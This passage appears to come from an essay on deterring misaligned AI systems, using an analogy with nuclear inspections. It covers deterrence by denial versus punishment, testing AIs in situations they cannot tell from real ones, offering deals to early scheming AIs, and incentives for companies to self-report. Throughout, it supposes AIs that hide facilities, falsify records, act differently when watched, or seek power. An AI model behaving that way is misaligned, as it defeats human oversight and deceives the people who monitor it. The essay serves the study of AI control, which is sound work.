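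For this reason, preventing success is more promising than punishment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which discusses states that threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, calls these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial works on any AI that chooses its actions by their results, whatever it wants, because an attempt that is bound to fail gains it nothing. But denial requires inspectors to find the hidden plant in time to shut it down. Late detection, which may still discourage a government, might be of very little use against an AI.

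Inspectors could also make the AI unsure when it is being watched. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a case in which punishment is impossible but people can test an AI in situations that resemble real ones. If the AI can't tell tests from real situations, it may behave well in both, or misbehave in a test and reveal itself. A company could place fake supplier offers among the real ones and see how its production AI responds.

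The remaining option is to raise W by offering the AI something. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that some safety researchers want to offer misaligned systems money or computing power if they work honestly or turn themselves in. In the example, deterring an AI with nothing to lose would require a 100% chance of catching it. A reward that the AI valued at 20 would reduce this to 80% if it believed the promise, or to 90% if it thought there was only an even chance that people would keep the promise.

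According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the main problem in making a deal with an AI is convincing it that people will keep their side. An AI cannot sue over a broken promise, so people would have to offer more to make up for its doubts. A system with a good chance of taking power might also want a large share of control over the future, so Redwood concentrates on earlier and weaker systems. These systems could be useful to inspectors, since an AI that kept the records would know better than anyone which entries were false.

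Ordinary penalties can still influence the people around the AI. A company that faces a large fine for an undeclared factory has a reason to count its own robots, even if it never meant to break the rules. But if the fine is just as large for a factory the company reports voluntarily, its managers may prefer not to look. The IAEA's board allowed for this distinction in November 2004, when it expressed "serious concern" about South Korea's experiments, welcomed the government's cooperation, and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.
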